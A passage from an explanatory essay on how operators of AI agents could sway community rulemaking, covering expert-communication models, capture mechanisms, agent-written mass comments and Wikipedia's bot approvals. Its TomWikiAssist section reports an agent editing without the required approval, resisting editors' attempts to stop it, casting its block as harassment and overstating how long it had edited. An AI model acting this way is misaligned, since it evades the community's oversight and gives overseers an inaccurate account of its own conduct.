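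Delegation also works only if the community cannot overrule the operator. When he sets the limit at 0.35, the volunteers can work out that 0.30 was best and will be tempted to change it. If he expects them to, he will inflate his figure, and they will have to discount his advice again. But giving up the power to overrule him is dangerous when nobody is sure how biased he is, and his bias may grow if he takes a job with a company that sells agents. A community that has made him its only maintainer may also find it hard to take the authority back. The low losses from delegation therefore do not justify giving an operator permanent control.

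### Hearing experts who want opposite things

A community that makes the final decision itself can consult more than one expert. In *A Model of Expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (2001) study a decision-maker who hears in turn from two experts, both fully informed and biased. If the experts are biased in the same direction, hearing both is never better than hearing one. If they are biased in opposite directions, hearing both always helps, though the decision-maker doesn't learn everything unless the experts can also rebut each other.

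Suppose the operator recommends a limit of 0.6, and the second expert is a volunteer who undoes agents' mistakes and would prefer a limit below the best one. If she knows the facts and accepts 0.6, her agreement is evidence that the figure isn't inflated, because she would have wanted to expose it if it were. Agreement from a second company that sells agents is weaker evidence, because that company would also benefit from an inflated limit.

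Four vendors on a panel therefore don't provide balance. Each may still add facts, because a real vendor mostly knows about its own agents, whereas Krishna and Morgan assume that every expert knows everything. Choosing experts with opposing biases also has limits. In an earlier version of the paper, Krishna and Morgan (1999) write that "a cabinet of extremists is of no value". A community would learn little about the right limit from an operator who opposes every restriction and a volunteer who wants to ban agents.

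The advantage of opposed experts also depends on who decides. *A Delegation-Based Theory of Expertise* finds that when the decision-maker delegates, a second expert can help even if he is as biased as the first, and equal biases are better than opposite ones. Krishna and Morgan's result is the relevant one for volunteers who want to decide for themselves.

In theory, a decision-maker can learn the whole truth by asking the experts to report at the same time. Wolitzky describes arrangements in which the decision-maker responds to any disagreement with an extreme choice that both experts dislike, so neither dares to lie. These arrangements break down when the experts' biases are large and each expert has even a small chance of being honestly mistaken. Volunteers would also be unlikely to adopt an extreme rule just because two experts had given them different numbers.

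A more practical idea is to split the question between operators with different interests. Suppose the wiki must limit both the number of edits and the size of each edit. One operator wants more edits but doesn't care about their size, while another wants larger edits but doesn't care about their number. The wiki can ask the first about size and the second about number, and neither has a reason to mislead it. Wolitzky's notes include the general result, due to Marco Battaglini, and a complication that arises when the two limits compete for the same scarce resource, such as volunteers' time for checking edits. The first operator will then understate the best size to leave room for more edits.

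Further discussion with a single expert achieves much less. Wolitzky gives an example with a bias of 0.1. The expert first reveals whether x is above 0.2, and a random draw then determines whether he may say more. The uncertainty makes him more candid at the first step. But the community's expected loss falls only from about 0.031 to 0.030, so a wiki is unlikely to find the random draw worthwhile.

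### Asking for evidence

So far the operator could say anything, true or false. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom studied the case in which the informed party can withhold information but cannot lie, as *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* summarises their approach. An operator in this position can either publish a complete record that proves x or keep quiet.

At a bias of 0.3, the volunteers learn nothing from an operator's words alone, but they can learn from whether he publishes his records. If they at first treat silence as average and set a limit of 0.5, an operator whose records prove 0.6 publishes them, because silence would get him a stricter limit. One whose records prove 0.4 wants 0.7, so he stays quiet and gets 0.5, which is closer to what he wants. Everyone who stays quiet therefore has a figure below 0.5, and their average is 0.25. Once the volunteers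 realise this, they respond to silence with 0.25, and the operator at 0.4 now prefers to publish. The average among those still silent drops to 0.125, then to about 0.06, and so on towards zero. In the end every operator with anything better than the worst possible record publishes it, and the community's loss is zero. The community keeps the decision throughout, and it needs to know only that the operator wants a looser limit, not his exact bias.

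This result is much better than advice can offer, but it depends on the volunteers knowing that the operator has the evidence. Suppose there is a one in four chance that he kept no usable records. His silence could then be innocent, and the fair response to it is a limit of one third. Operators whose records would justify a lower limit can stay silent and get the same limit as those who have no records. The community loses about 0.037, still less than half of what it would lose with an uninformed guess.

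An operator who doesn't produce logs often has an innocent reason. A hobbyist may never have saved any, and a company with petabytes of records may not have searched them yet. A community can reduce doubt about the reason by requiring operators to keep logs from the start, since an operator who then says he has none is admitting that he broke a rule.

Volunteers also have to be willing to assume the worst when an operator doesn't provide records. This is uncomfortable on a site whose members try to assume good faith, and it can be unfair to an operator who is protecting a customer's privacy. It helps if the community says in advance which records it expects and how it will set the limit without them, so that operators can see a stricter limit as a standing rule rather than an accusation.

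An operator can edit a log file or publish only his agent's best week. Volunteers can guard against selective publication by choosing the period themselves, and against edited logs by comparing a sample of entries with the site's own edit history, which the operator does not control. They can check error rates and numbers of edits this way, but not a claim that a review requirement would make his agent too expensive to run, because they have no records of his costs. They have to discount that claim as they would any advice from an interested party.

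## How participation turns into capture

An operator who wants a looser rule can recommend one. He can also choose the question the volunteers discuss, keep arguing after they have given up, withhold facts, pay for things the community needs, benefit from an outlook its members already share, or have agents write his comments. Most of these are also ordinary ways of taking part, and an operator may use them without meaning any harm. No study has yet documented agent operators using them in a small community. The evidence comes from older wikis, American policymaking and experiments on persuasion, so it can show how such influence works but not how often operators exert it.

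### Who has a reason to turn up

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why a few people with a lot at stake often defeat many people who each have a little at stake. Suppose a wiki with 600 members requires operators to have a person check every edit an agent makes, and one operator proposes dropping the requirement for a year. He would save 300 hours of staff time, but each member would spend an extra hour repairing mistakes, for a total of 600 hours.

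Arguing the case properly takes about 10 hours of reading, collecting examples and replying. If the operator's arguments raise his chance of success by 10 percentage points, they are worth 30 hours to him, so he takes part. A member who spent 10 hours would save herself at most one hour, even if she were certain to win. If the members split the work of a single advocate, each would contribute one minute. But each benefits whether or not she contributes, so each has a reason to leave the work to the others.

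Olson's calculation predicts less participation than actually occurs. Unpaid encyclopedia writers don't count their hours this way, and 42 of them took part in Wikipedia's March 2026 decision on machine-written articles. His logic probably fits dull rules better, such as how long operators must keep their logs, because operators may be the only people who care about them.

### Choosing the question and writing the first draft

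The volunteers who do turn up usually argue about a proposal that somebody else wrote. An operator might draft a wiki's first rule on agents, allowing each agent 300 edits a day as long as the edits are labelled. The volunteers will then discuss whether 300 is too many and what the label should look like. They may not ask whether agents should need approval before they start, because the draft doesn't mention approval. The operator's draft saves the volunteers work, but anyone who wants a different kind of rule now has to write one too.

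For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts about how companies influence American policy. The experts mentioned agenda-setting most often, in 15 of 17 interviews. Some worried that companies set the terms for later regulation when they publish their own safety policies. Others said companies steer discussions towards technical detail. A former congressional staffer compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics, which it knows better and can produce more easily.

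The count shows which mechanisms the experts considered important, but those mechanisms may not have changed any policy. The interviewer gave the experts a table of possible mechanisms and asked which mattered most. The sample left out anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy.

Early rules can also last a long time. *The Evolution of Wikipedia's Norm Network* (Heaberlin and DeDeo, 2015) mapped 1,976 pages about the English Wikipedia's norms and the links between them. Editors had created more than half of the policy and guideline pages by May 2005, before the number of active editors reached a fifth of its later peak. The paper measured a page's prominence by how likely a reader following links at random is to land on it. Pages' prominence in 2001 and in 2015 had a correlation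 of 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect match.

Some early norms, such as neutrality, may have lasted because they were good. Editors can also rewrite a page without changing its place in the network, so the study does not show that the first authors' wording survived. But many communities are now writing their first rules on agents, often with few people in the discussion, and later members may build on whatever those people adopt.

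A volunteer can check whether an operator's first draft influenced a rule by comparing the draft with the adopted version and with what people asked for along the way. A wiki keeps all of this in its page histories. If the rule closely follows the draft and nobody discussed an alternative, the operator probably set the agenda. If the volunteers debated a rival draft and rejected it, they may simply have preferred the operator's.

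### Outlasting the volunteers

An operator with paid staff can answer every message, attend every meeting and resubmit a failed proposal. A volunteer does this after work, until she gets tired of it. Rough consensus gives some protection against a large group but not much against a persistent one, because an objector who stops replying looks much like one who has changed her mind. Timothy Simcoe found that internet standards took longer to agree as commercial interest in them grew, and long disputes favor people who are paid to take part. A community should be suspicious of a proposal that keeps coming back without new arguments and passes once its opponents have left, but someone should ask those opponents why they left, since they may just have lost interest.

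People who stay also tend to end up in charge. In *Laboratories of Oligarchy?*, Shaw and Hill (2014) used the full editing records of 683 large wikis on Wikia, a commercial host, from 2004 to April 2010 to test the "iron law of oligarchy". This is the sociologist Robert Michels's claim that as a voluntary organisation grows, a small group of early members takes control and their interests drift away from everyone else's.

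The wikis mostly fitted the claim. With each 2.7-fold increase in contributors, the odds that a wiki would add a new administrator fell by about a fifth. A 1% rise in registered accounts went with a 3% rise in administrators' edits to the pages used for running the wiki, and with a 5% rise in the number of experienced members' edits that administrators undid.

These are averages, and some wikis were more democratic. Undoing an edit can also be useful maintenance, so the study is stronger evidence that early members keep power than that they misuse it. An operator who joins a young wiki and stays may still gain more influence than one who arrives later with better arguments.

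The Croatian edition of Wikipedia is a well-documented case of misuse. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (Kharazian, Starbird and Hill, 2023) describes how a small group of administrators controlled it from at least 2011 to 2020, gave its articles a far-right slant and blocked editors who objected. Between 2017 and 2020, its article on Jasenovac, a Second World War concentration camp, described it as a "collection and labor camp". The Serbian edition was similar in age and faced similar threats, but largely avoided such a takeover. To find out why, Kharazian and colleagues interviewed 15 people in 2022: five editors of the Croatian edition, four of the Serbian, one of the English, and five people who worked across many editions.

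Both editions were worth taking over because each had a large audience and nationalist stories appealed to many of its readers. They differed in who could gain power and how others could remove them. A founder of the Serbian edition recalled giving administrator rights to anyone who kept editing for a month, and after two months making them "bureaucrats", who can appoint other administrators. The Serbian edition also adopted written procedures for removing administrators, and only people with accounts at least three months old could vote on them.

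The founders of the Croatian Wikipedia drifted away between 2005 and 2007, and a second generation took over. For a time, the new group's leader was practically the only active bureaucrat. Another administrator installed friends in key posts, including two with access to the technical data that Wikipedia uses to catch people running several accounts. The group settled its positions in private chats and used fake accounts to rig elections, and the site had no written procedure for removing the group's members from office.

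Their motives were ideological and personal, whereas an operator's would more likely be commercial. The interviewees were also recalling events from up to 18 years earlier, and the Serbian edition could draw editors from a larger population of speakers. Even so, the comparison suggests that to control a wiki's rules on agents for years, an operator would need a hand in appointing administrators and a way to keep out anyone who might remove him. Other members could see some of the signs, such as the same few people making every appointment, decisions made without public discussion, and blocks on critics.

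### Controlling the facts

An operator can influence people who depend on him for information even without an official position, because he can publish only the figures that suit him. Governments can depend on companies in the same way. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes policymakers who know their own expertise is limited and turn for information to dominant technology companies, which have a stake in the answer.

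Experts in nine of the interviews by Wei and colleagues named this sort of selective disclosure as an important channel of influence. Examples included OpenAI publishing less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, and companies publicising responsible uses of AI to suggest that regulation was less necessary.

A company could also do the opposite and supply more information than anyone can read, which the legal scholar Wendy Wagner called "information capture". Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of it in 2,664 public comments on 40 American proposals and requests for information about AI. They used a language model to extract each comment's cited sources, then compared the groups, controlling for comment length.

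Businesses cited fewer sources than any other kind of organisation. Universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many, and trade associations about two-thirds more. About half of the business comments cited the company's own work, but that share didn't differ reliably from the other groups'. The low citation counts are fairly good evidence that companies weren't overwhelming officials with references. They have less bearing on selective disclosure, because citations don't include records that a company withholds. Companies can also reach officials in other ways, including lobbying and the press.

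Selective disclosure is hard to prove when the operator holds the evidence. The best clue is probably that he gives detailed numbers for every question except the one that is awkward for him.

### Paying for people and infrastructure

A company that sells agents may employ a project's most active maintainer, pay for the project's servers or give its members free use of a model. Small communities need this kind of help. Even if the company asks for nothing in return, it gains influence if people avoid decisions that could end the arrangement. For example, if one operator pays a project's entire server bill of $6,000 a year, a maintainer who wants to ban that operator's agent has to consider how the project would replace the money.

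Money can also change who takes part without changing anyone's mind. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues said that companies can support people who already agree with them instead of paying others to change their views. An administrator who has always liked agents might argue for them two hours a week as a volunteer and 40 as an employee. She would be just as sincere, but no one on the other side would have as much time.

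Several experts also discussed industry funding for government posts, including technical ones. The former congressional staffer thought more technical expertise in congressional offices sometimes made the most extreme regulation less likely. That could be a step towards capture, or the technical staff could have been right that those proposals wouldn't work.

A community can compare how paid and unpaid administrators decide similar cases. If administrators who work for operators approve 90% of agents and the others approve 60%, the pay may be the cause, but people who like agents are also more likely to take such jobs. A change in one administrator's decisions after she takes the job would be better evidence that the pay matters.

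### A shared outlook

Influence can also work without payment or planning. In a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's volume on capture, the law professor James Kwak described "cultural capture", in which regulators come to see issues the way the industry does. Writing about finance, he thought regulators were more likely to adopt bankers' views if they saw bankers as people like themselves, looked up to them, or belonged to the same social networks.

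Interviewees described status as an important channel in seven of the interviews by Wei and colleagues. One expert thought elected officials wanted to be close to fashionable technology executives. Another said that executives who opposed regulation dismissed outside experts as out of date and claimed that only people who build AI understand it. No interviewee suggested that regulators identified with the AI industry the way Kwak described for finance.

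The maintainers of software projects and the people who build coding agents often have the same training, use the same tools and go to the same conferences. So a maintainer may, without noticing, give more weight to an agent builder's opinion than to a complaint from a user who cannot program.

This kind of influence is the hardest to demonstrate, because the people affected sincerely believe what they say. One test is to compare how maintainers responded to equally good objections from different people. If they replied in detail to every engineer but dismissed the volunteers who clean up after agents, familiarity or status may explain the difference. A better test would be to have maintainers judge the arguments without knowing who wrote them.

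### Comments written by agents

On the wiki with 600 members, the operator had to spend 10 hours arguing his case. With an agent to read the discussion, draft replies and post them, he might spend six minutes. The table shows how much each participant would have to raise their chance of getting the result they want for the effort to be worthwhile.

| Participant | Hours at stake | Shift needed if arguing takes 10 hours | Shift needed if it takes six minutes |
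|---|---|---|---|
| Operator on a large wiki | 300 | 3.3 percentage points | 0.03 points |
| Operator on a small wiki | 5 | Never worthwhile | 2 points |
| Ordinary member | 1 | Never worthwhile | 10 points |

Small wikis are the most vulnerable. Arguing about one wiki's rules would once have taken an operator 10 hours, and the rules were not important enough to him to justify that time. With agents, he could take part in discussions on a thousand such wikis in 100 hours. Where only five people take part, one more voice might well shift the chance of a given outcome by 10 percentage points. Members can use agents too, but somebody still has to read all the comments. If volunteers need five minutes to read and answer each one, 200 comments will take them almost 17 hours. They could ask an agent for a summary, but would then have to trust the summary.

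Mass commenting began before today's language models. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecoms, received almost 22 million comments on its proposal to repeal net neutrality rules. According to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments*, only about 6% were unique, and on nine occasions more than 75,000 arrived in the same second. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, points out that officials detected the fake comments only because hundreds of thousands were so alike. A language model can easily avoid that similarity by wording each comment differently.

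In a more recent case, Southern California's regional air quality agency proposed fees on gas heaters in 2025. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a story from the Los Angeles Times, reports that CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered" platform for campaigns, generated more than 20,000 comments against the plan. The agency normally gets at most a handful of comments on an item. Its staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, and of the five who replied, three knew nothing about their messages. The board rejected the proposal seven to five.

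The headline overstates the evidence. It is unclear how the campaign used AI, and five replies are too few to estimate how many comments were fake. The board had other reasons to hesitate. Many residents objected to the cost, a campaign consultant said almost 40 local governments were opposed, and a federal prosecutor had warned he would go to court to challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances.

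Some consultations have received very few AI-written comments. For *AI Isn’t Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)*, the Technology Policy Institute ran 144 comments from two specialised FCC proceedings through a detector, which classed 131 as fully human and two as fully AI-written. Most came from companies, trade groups and advocacy organisations, so the result may not hold for subjects that attract mass campaigns. Even large agencies can be unprepared for such campaigns. *Tax Regulations* (2026), a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO, found that AI-generated comments made it harder for the US tax agency to identify duplicates, and that the agency had no policy for handling AI-generated comments.

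A flood of comments can influence a decision even where numbers aren't supposed to decide it. Marcum and Paine (2026), former federal officials who had to answer public comments, note in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that American law does not require agencies to consider how many comments they receive. Wikipedia's requests for comment and the IETF's rough consensus are not votes either. But an editor closing a discussion with 60 accounts on one side and four on the other will find the numbers hard to ignore. Agents could easily supply 60 accounts, since those on DSEwiki posted under more than 3,700 names.

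An agent may also argue more persuasively than a person. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI moved it 4.6 points more than they did.

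A second experiment suggested that the AI's advantage came largely from how much information it could supply. Debaters who had practised against the AI and studied its replies still trailed it by 4.1 points, but the gap disappeared when the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length. Normally it produced 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters had needed about 95 seconds to write 54.

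Wiki volunteers may be harder to persuade than the experiment's participants. The AI's advantage was smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points, versus 7.0 among those who knew less), and experienced editors know their own site well. They can also take a day to reply and check claims together, which the participants could not do. A lone maintainer answering a fluent agent late at night is more like the participants.

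Agent-written comments are hard to identify by their style. Wikipedia lets editors hide comments that are obviously machine-written, but a careful operator can remove the obvious signs. Volunteers may learn more from a burst of new accounts, long replies that arrive within seconds, or commenters who never edit anything else. They can also ask people to confirm that they wrote their comments, as the Californian agency did.

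### Persuasion by the better informed

Operators could object that much of this is just persuasion. They know more about agents than the volunteers do, so volunteers who listen to them should change their minds fairly often. Wei and colleagues accept part of this argument and consider some industry participation desirable. Taking part also doesn't guarantee influence. Tran and colleagues cite a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of the agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text.

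Capture, unlike persuasion, leaves the people a rule should protect worse off and depends on something other than reasons they could check. For example, an operator might convince a wiki to stop checking every agent edit. If he opened his logs and the volunteers found one mistake in a sample of 500 edits they chose themselves, he persuaded them. They would probably have made the same decision if someone with no stake had shown them the same logs.

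If he showed the volunteers only his best week, or if 40 of his supporters were his own agents, they might well have decided differently had they known. But if the rule turns out to suit the wiki and its readers, he has not captured it. The volunteers would still have good reason to reopen the decision and trust him less, because he misled them.

Persuasion by volume is harder to classify. Each of an agent's claims may be true and easy to check, but if it makes 40 in an afternoon, nobody will check them all. The volunteers then rely on the operator's choice of which facts to include, much as they would if he had published only part of his logs. An argument that succeeds only because nobody has time to check it should not count as persuasion by the better informed.

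A shared outlook is harder still to judge, because nobody has hidden anything and the maintainers would make the same decision again with the same facts. Carpenter and Moss would not call it capture unless the industry had cultivated that outlook on purpose. If the resulting rule is bad, treating it as an honest mistake and bringing in people who see agents differently is probably fairer than accusing the operator of wrongdoing.

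## Wikipedia: bot operators as regulators, and an AI agent's operator as outsider

For many years, bot operators in the Bot Approvals Group have decided which other bots may edit Wikipedia. In March 2026, Wikipedia's editors dealt with a different sort of operator, a technology executive whose AI agent was writing articles without approval. They blocked the agent and, about two weeks later, adopted a stricter rule on machine-written text. The operator gave his side to journalists, but there is no sign that he helped make the rule.

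### How a bot gets approved

Suppose an editor wants to run a bot that replaces dead links with links to archived copies. Under Wikipedia's bot policy, as it stood in 2024, she first files a public request that describes the task and links to discussions in which other editors supported it. She should be in good standing and have experience with that kind of work. The bot must be useful and harmless, and must not waste the site's resources. It also needs its own account, with a name that shows it is automated.

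Other editors can then ask questions or object. The policy encourages operators to notify the people whose pages the bot will affect, since those people may not follow the page where requests appear.

Next, a member of the group usually authorises a short trial and sets its length. The operator watches the bot, checks its edits and repairs its mistakes. The bot must run slowly enough for others to check the edits too. If something goes wrong, the group can order a longer trial.

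The group then approves or declines the task. It can decline even a bot that works perfectly if the operator hasn't shown that the community wants it. Approval covers only the task in the request, so an operator who later wants the same bot to rename categories will usually have to file again. The group can skip the trial for simple, uncontroversial tasks and quickly decline hopeless requests.

After approval, a bureaucrat, one of the few editors who can grant special rights, flags the account as a bot. The flag lifts some technical limits and hides the bot's edits by default from the list of recent changes, which volunteers watch for vandalism. Bots normally make no more than 20 edits a minute, but at that rate a single bot could make 28,800 a day. Hiding these edits keeps the list usable, but it also means fewer people are watching when an approved bot goes wrong.

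Any administrator may block a bot that runs without approval or does something its approval doesn't cover. If the bot has a stop button, editors should try that first and then talk to the operator. Anyone who thinks the group made a mistake can ask for a review on a public noticeboard, which may lead to new conditions or the loss of approval. The policy quotes an editor, Headbomb, who compares approval to a driving licence. Even a good driver can get into trouble for driving without one, and having one doesn't make speeding legal.

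### Operators who judge other operators

Anyone who wants to join Wikipedia's Bot Approvals Group posts a statement about their experience and advertises the discussion on four noticeboards. After seven days, a bureaucrat who took no part in the discussion closes it. Members should have written and run bots themselves. When a newcomer asked on the group's talk page in 2022 whether it took on assistants, the editor Headbomb advised starting by commenting on other people's requests.

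Experience of running bots helps people judge other operators' requests. Someone whose own bot has damaged a few hundred pages knows what to ask about somebody else's. But she also has a stake in how requests are judged. If she runs several bots, she benefits when quick approvals are the norm, and a colleague whose request she reviews may later review hers.

The policy has no rule on whether a member may decide her own request. This is a little odd, because it requires an uninvolved bureaucrat to close the discussion when somebody wants to join the group. Members may well leave their own requests to colleagues by custom, and if one didn't, her decision would be on a public page where other operators could object.

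On paper, though, the gap is fairly wide, because a member could give an existing bot a new task without anyone else doing anything. The group can approve simple tasks without a trial, especially for operators it trusts, who presumably include its own members. A bureaucrat has to flag a new bot account, but a bot that already has the flag doesn't need another one for a second task.

The safeguards are stronger for bots with an administrator's powers, which can do more damage. Their operators must win support for the task in a widely read forum before the group checks whether the software works. An operator who keeps the code private must still show it to any administrator or member of the group who asks. The bureaucrat who grants the rights makes the final decision and must confirm that enough people supported the task and that the discussion was publicized enough. Members of the group may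 know better than anyone else whether a bot works, but that doesn't give them a better claim than other editors to decide whether Wikipedia should have it.

For ordinary bots the group judges both questions, although it should approve only tasks that have consensus. This is close to the economic models in which an expert decides freely within a limit the community has set. The group's bias is probably small as well, because its members are editors who suffer from bad bots like everyone else, and most of them presumably earn nothing from running good ones.

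The group could still have made unfair decisions under this design. Closed requests stay in a public archive, so somebody could check. If the group goes easy on its own members, their bots should malfunction more often after approval than other approved bots doing similar work, because weaker ones got through. Comparing malfunctions would be more useful than comparing approval rates, which would not settle the matter because experienced operators probably write better requests.

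The process also depends on people realising that it applies to them. The policy advises editors who use fast, semi-automated tools to ask for approval if in doubt. In July 2023 the editor Paradise Chronicle searched the archive for requests based on this advice or on two related rules, and found none. Headbomb could not remember a successful one either, though plenty of people had asked on the bot noticeboard how to apply, and administrators had blocked others. Unlike people who thought of themselves as bot operators, those who merely edited like bots mostly did not come forward. The owner of an AI agent could easily see himself as one of these editors rather than as a bot operator.

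### When other editors objected

Editors outside the group sometimes object to a bot it has approved. R. Stuart Geiger's chapter in Lovink and Tkacz's *Critical Point of View* (2011) describes an early dispute over HagermanBot, which added signatures to comments that people had left unsigned. Wikipedia asks people to sign their comments, and the group approved the bot, but some editors had left their comments unsigned on purpose and resented a bot signing for them. The operator gave them a way to opt out, and the dispute led to a general template that people can put on a page to keep bots away.

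The disagreement was about whether signing comments is a duty or a custom, and programming skill didn't help anyone answer that. Some of the people who cared most probably learned of the bot only when it signed their comments. But when they complained, a fellow editor who could change the software replied. They didn't win outright, since the policy still leaves most operators free to decide whether their bots obey the template, and another bot, SineBot, was signing people's comments in 2022.

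Geiger also describes a bot that stood for election to the Arbitration Committee, the panel of editors that settles Wikipedia's most serious disputes. An editor removed the bot's candidate statement, and the bot's account restored it, treating the removal as vandalism. Another editor removed it again and asked people to be serious. The bot's operator, Tawker, then restored the statement from his own account and argued that any editor, human or not, had the right to stand.

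The candidacy was probably at least half a joke, and no bot has ever sat on the committee. But Tawker's argument works only if a bot is a member of the community separate from the person who programmed it. Otherwise, its operator would in effect hold the seat. The bot policy treats a bot's account as an alternative account of its operator, who is responsible for whatever the bot does.

### TomWikiAssist

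The account TomWikiAssist began editing in the first week of March 2026, according to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, the fullest description of the case. (Its author used Claude to help analyse the long discussions but wrote the final text himself.) The agent was built with Anthropic's model Claude and OpenClaw, software that lets a model act by itself. It edited pages on AI safety and long-term forecasting and created several articles, including one on Constitutional AI, a training method also developed at Anthropic.

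Volunteers accepted some of the agent's changes at first. On about 6 March, one of them noticed that an article read like the output of a language model. Malwarebytes' *Wikipedia’s AI agent row likely just the beginning of the bot-ocalypse* (2026) identifies this volunteer as SecretSpectre. When editors asked, the agent replied that it was an AI and had not applied for approval, and it put a notice on its user page. IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026) reports that the agent also claimed to check its citations against databases of academic papers. It later said it had not applied because the approval process was slow.

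Even with a faster process, an agent that picked its own topics and wrote whole articles would have had almost no chance of approval. Wikipedia already had a guideline against using a language model to write new articles from scratch. Its bot policy also bars unsupervised bots from making changes that normally need human judgment, including even spelling corrections, unless the operator can show that no mistakes will arise or the community has agreed to let the task run unsupervised.

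An administrator called Chaotic Enby blocked the account for running as an unapproved bot. Some days later, Chaotic Enby asked what the agent had been for. The agent answered at length and named the man it said was its operator. Editors also posted text meant to make the agent stop. This seemed to work the first time but not the second, and one editor thought the operator had changed the agent's code in between.

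The agent then complained about that editor's conduct. The block prevented it from using the usual noticeboard for such complaints, so it wrote on its own talk page and asked any uninvolved editor to file the complaint on the noticeboard. It objected that the editor had called it a "clanker", an insulting word for a robot. It also described the attempt to shut it down as harassment and the questions about its operator's identity as an attack on a private individual. Because of this post, it lost access to its talk page as well.

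In *The Interrogation*, a post on its blog dated 12 March, TomWikiAssist accepted that the block was fair but objected again to the questions about who was behind it. The Wikipedian noticed that the post left out the complaint the agent had filed. The agent also wrote that it had been editing "for weeks", as quoted in Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook After Getting Banned* (2026). If The Wikipedian's dates are right, it had been editing for less than a week.

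Chaotic Enby had good reason to ask whether a person had told the agent to edit Wikipedia. The agent replied that its operator had set a general direction but that it had chosen the articles itself, and that he had not reviewed the edits before they appeared. The operator could have checked this against his instructions and logs, but the editors had only the agent's description of its own behaviour. The bot policy tells operators not to answer messages about a bot from the bot's account, and this advice is more important when the agent readily writes replies itself.

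### What the operator objected to

The operator was Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of Covexent, which makes AI-based financial modelling software. He told 404 Media, which broke the story in *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*, that important material was missing from Wikipedia and that he thought the agent could do a decent job of adding it. According to Gizmodo, he called the ban an "overreaction" and objected to attempts to shut the agent down and find out who ran it. He also said he "might have suggested" that the agent write about the experience, so the angry blog posts may have been partly his idea.

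Jacobs told the journalist Bill Adair in an interview for Nieman Lab, "I was surprised how upset some people got", which became the headline. Nieman Lab's *The Weekly Wrap* (2026) also quotes him describing people as "quite disoriented and terrified", and he added that he was trying to empathise with them. According to *Wikipedia's Zero Tolerance AI Policy*, a newsletter from Beutler Ink, a consultancy that works on Wikipedia for clients, Jacobs thought the community was burying its head in the sand about new tools.

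Jacobs's complaint about identity has some merit. Wikipedia strictly forbids people to reveal an editor's real name, and the bot policy requires an operator to identify only his Wikipedia account. According to the agent, an editor asked for Jacobs's GitHub and LinkedIn accounts, which would have gone well beyond that requirement. But the editors were searching for a person because nobody had come forward to take responsibility for the agent. Jacobs could have made the search unnecessary by registering an account under any name he liked and answering questions from it.

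"Overreaction" is harder to defend. The agent had broken two rules, and a block is the ordinary response to an unapproved bot. The bot policy also recommends a "soft" block in such cases, which lets the operator register another account. If Chaotic Enby followed that advice, Jacobs lost the use of an agent that should not have been editing, but he could still have edited Wikipedia himself.

Jacobs was right that some editors were frightened. One wrote of AI agents that "the project will be destroyed by it". According to The Wikipedian, this agent had caused far more drama on its talk page than damage to the encyclopedia. But an editor could reasonably worry less about a few articles on forecasting than about the next thousand agents, most of which might not reply when asked whether they were AI.

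One such case came up on 19 March, when editors reported an account called HermeneuticMind that was adding machine-written text to a range of articles and ignoring warnings. It connected through home internet addresses, which made it hard to trace. The account went quiet, and an administrator blocked it. Nobody came forward to explain or defend it, so its operator was less helpful than Jacobs.

He could have been even more useful, because he knew what he had told the agent to do and what he had changed along the way. He also seems to have had little money at stake in Wikipedia's rules, since his company does not sell editing agents. But in the press accounts, he talks only to journalists. The Wikipedian wrote to somebody it believed to be the operator but had received no answer by publication.

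Reports of the debate do not identify him, or the operator of any other AI agent, as a participant, though he may have joined a policy discussion under a name nobody recognised.

### The rule of March 2026

Editors began debating what protection Wikipedia had against AI agents before TomWikiAssist made its first edit. In mid-February they opened a thread on the Village Pump, the site's general discussion forum. It had drawn more than 140 comments from more than 36 people by the time The Wikipedian described it.

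Some editors thought the existing rule on bot-like editing already covered agents. That rule applies to fast or large-scale editing that causes errors or goes against consensus, whether or not a person does it. Others pointed out that an agent can edit as slowly as a person and still be a problem, as TomWikiAssist had been. A few suspected a hoax in which a person was pretending to be an agent. One editor replied that the community would have to respond the same way in either case.

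The request for comment that produced the new rule dealt with text rather than agents. The old guideline barred language models only from writing new articles from scratch. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports that Ilyas Lebleu, an editor, proposed extending it to existing articles. Lebleu was thinking of agents as well as people, and told Adair that an agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day".

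Editors adopted the rule on 20 March. It prohibits using language models "to generate or rewrite article content", with two exceptions. Editors may ask a model to suggest improvements to their own writing, as long as it adds no content of its own, and may use one to help translate if they know both languages. SiliconANGLE (2026) notes that the rule sets no specific penalties, though an editor who keeps breaking it may face suspension for disruptive editing.

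Beutler Ink and IBTimes UK put the count at 40 in favour and two against, while others put it at 44 to two. Adair's figure of more than 40 participants fits either count, and both show overwhelming support.

Such agreement was new. In Tech Newsday's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content in articles, allows limited editing use* (2026), Chaotic Enby explained that earlier proposals had failed even though editors agreed on the need for change, because some found the wording too vague and others too rigid. Semafor's *Wikipedia bans use of AI to ‘generate or rewrite’ articles* (2026) quotes one editor who described a shift in mood from "cautious optimism" to "genuine worry".

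The new rule's simplicity probably helped too. Hannah Clover, the 2024 Wikimedian of the Year, praised it as simple and clear. David Lovett, a veteran editor who writes about Wikipedia, wanted something stricter.

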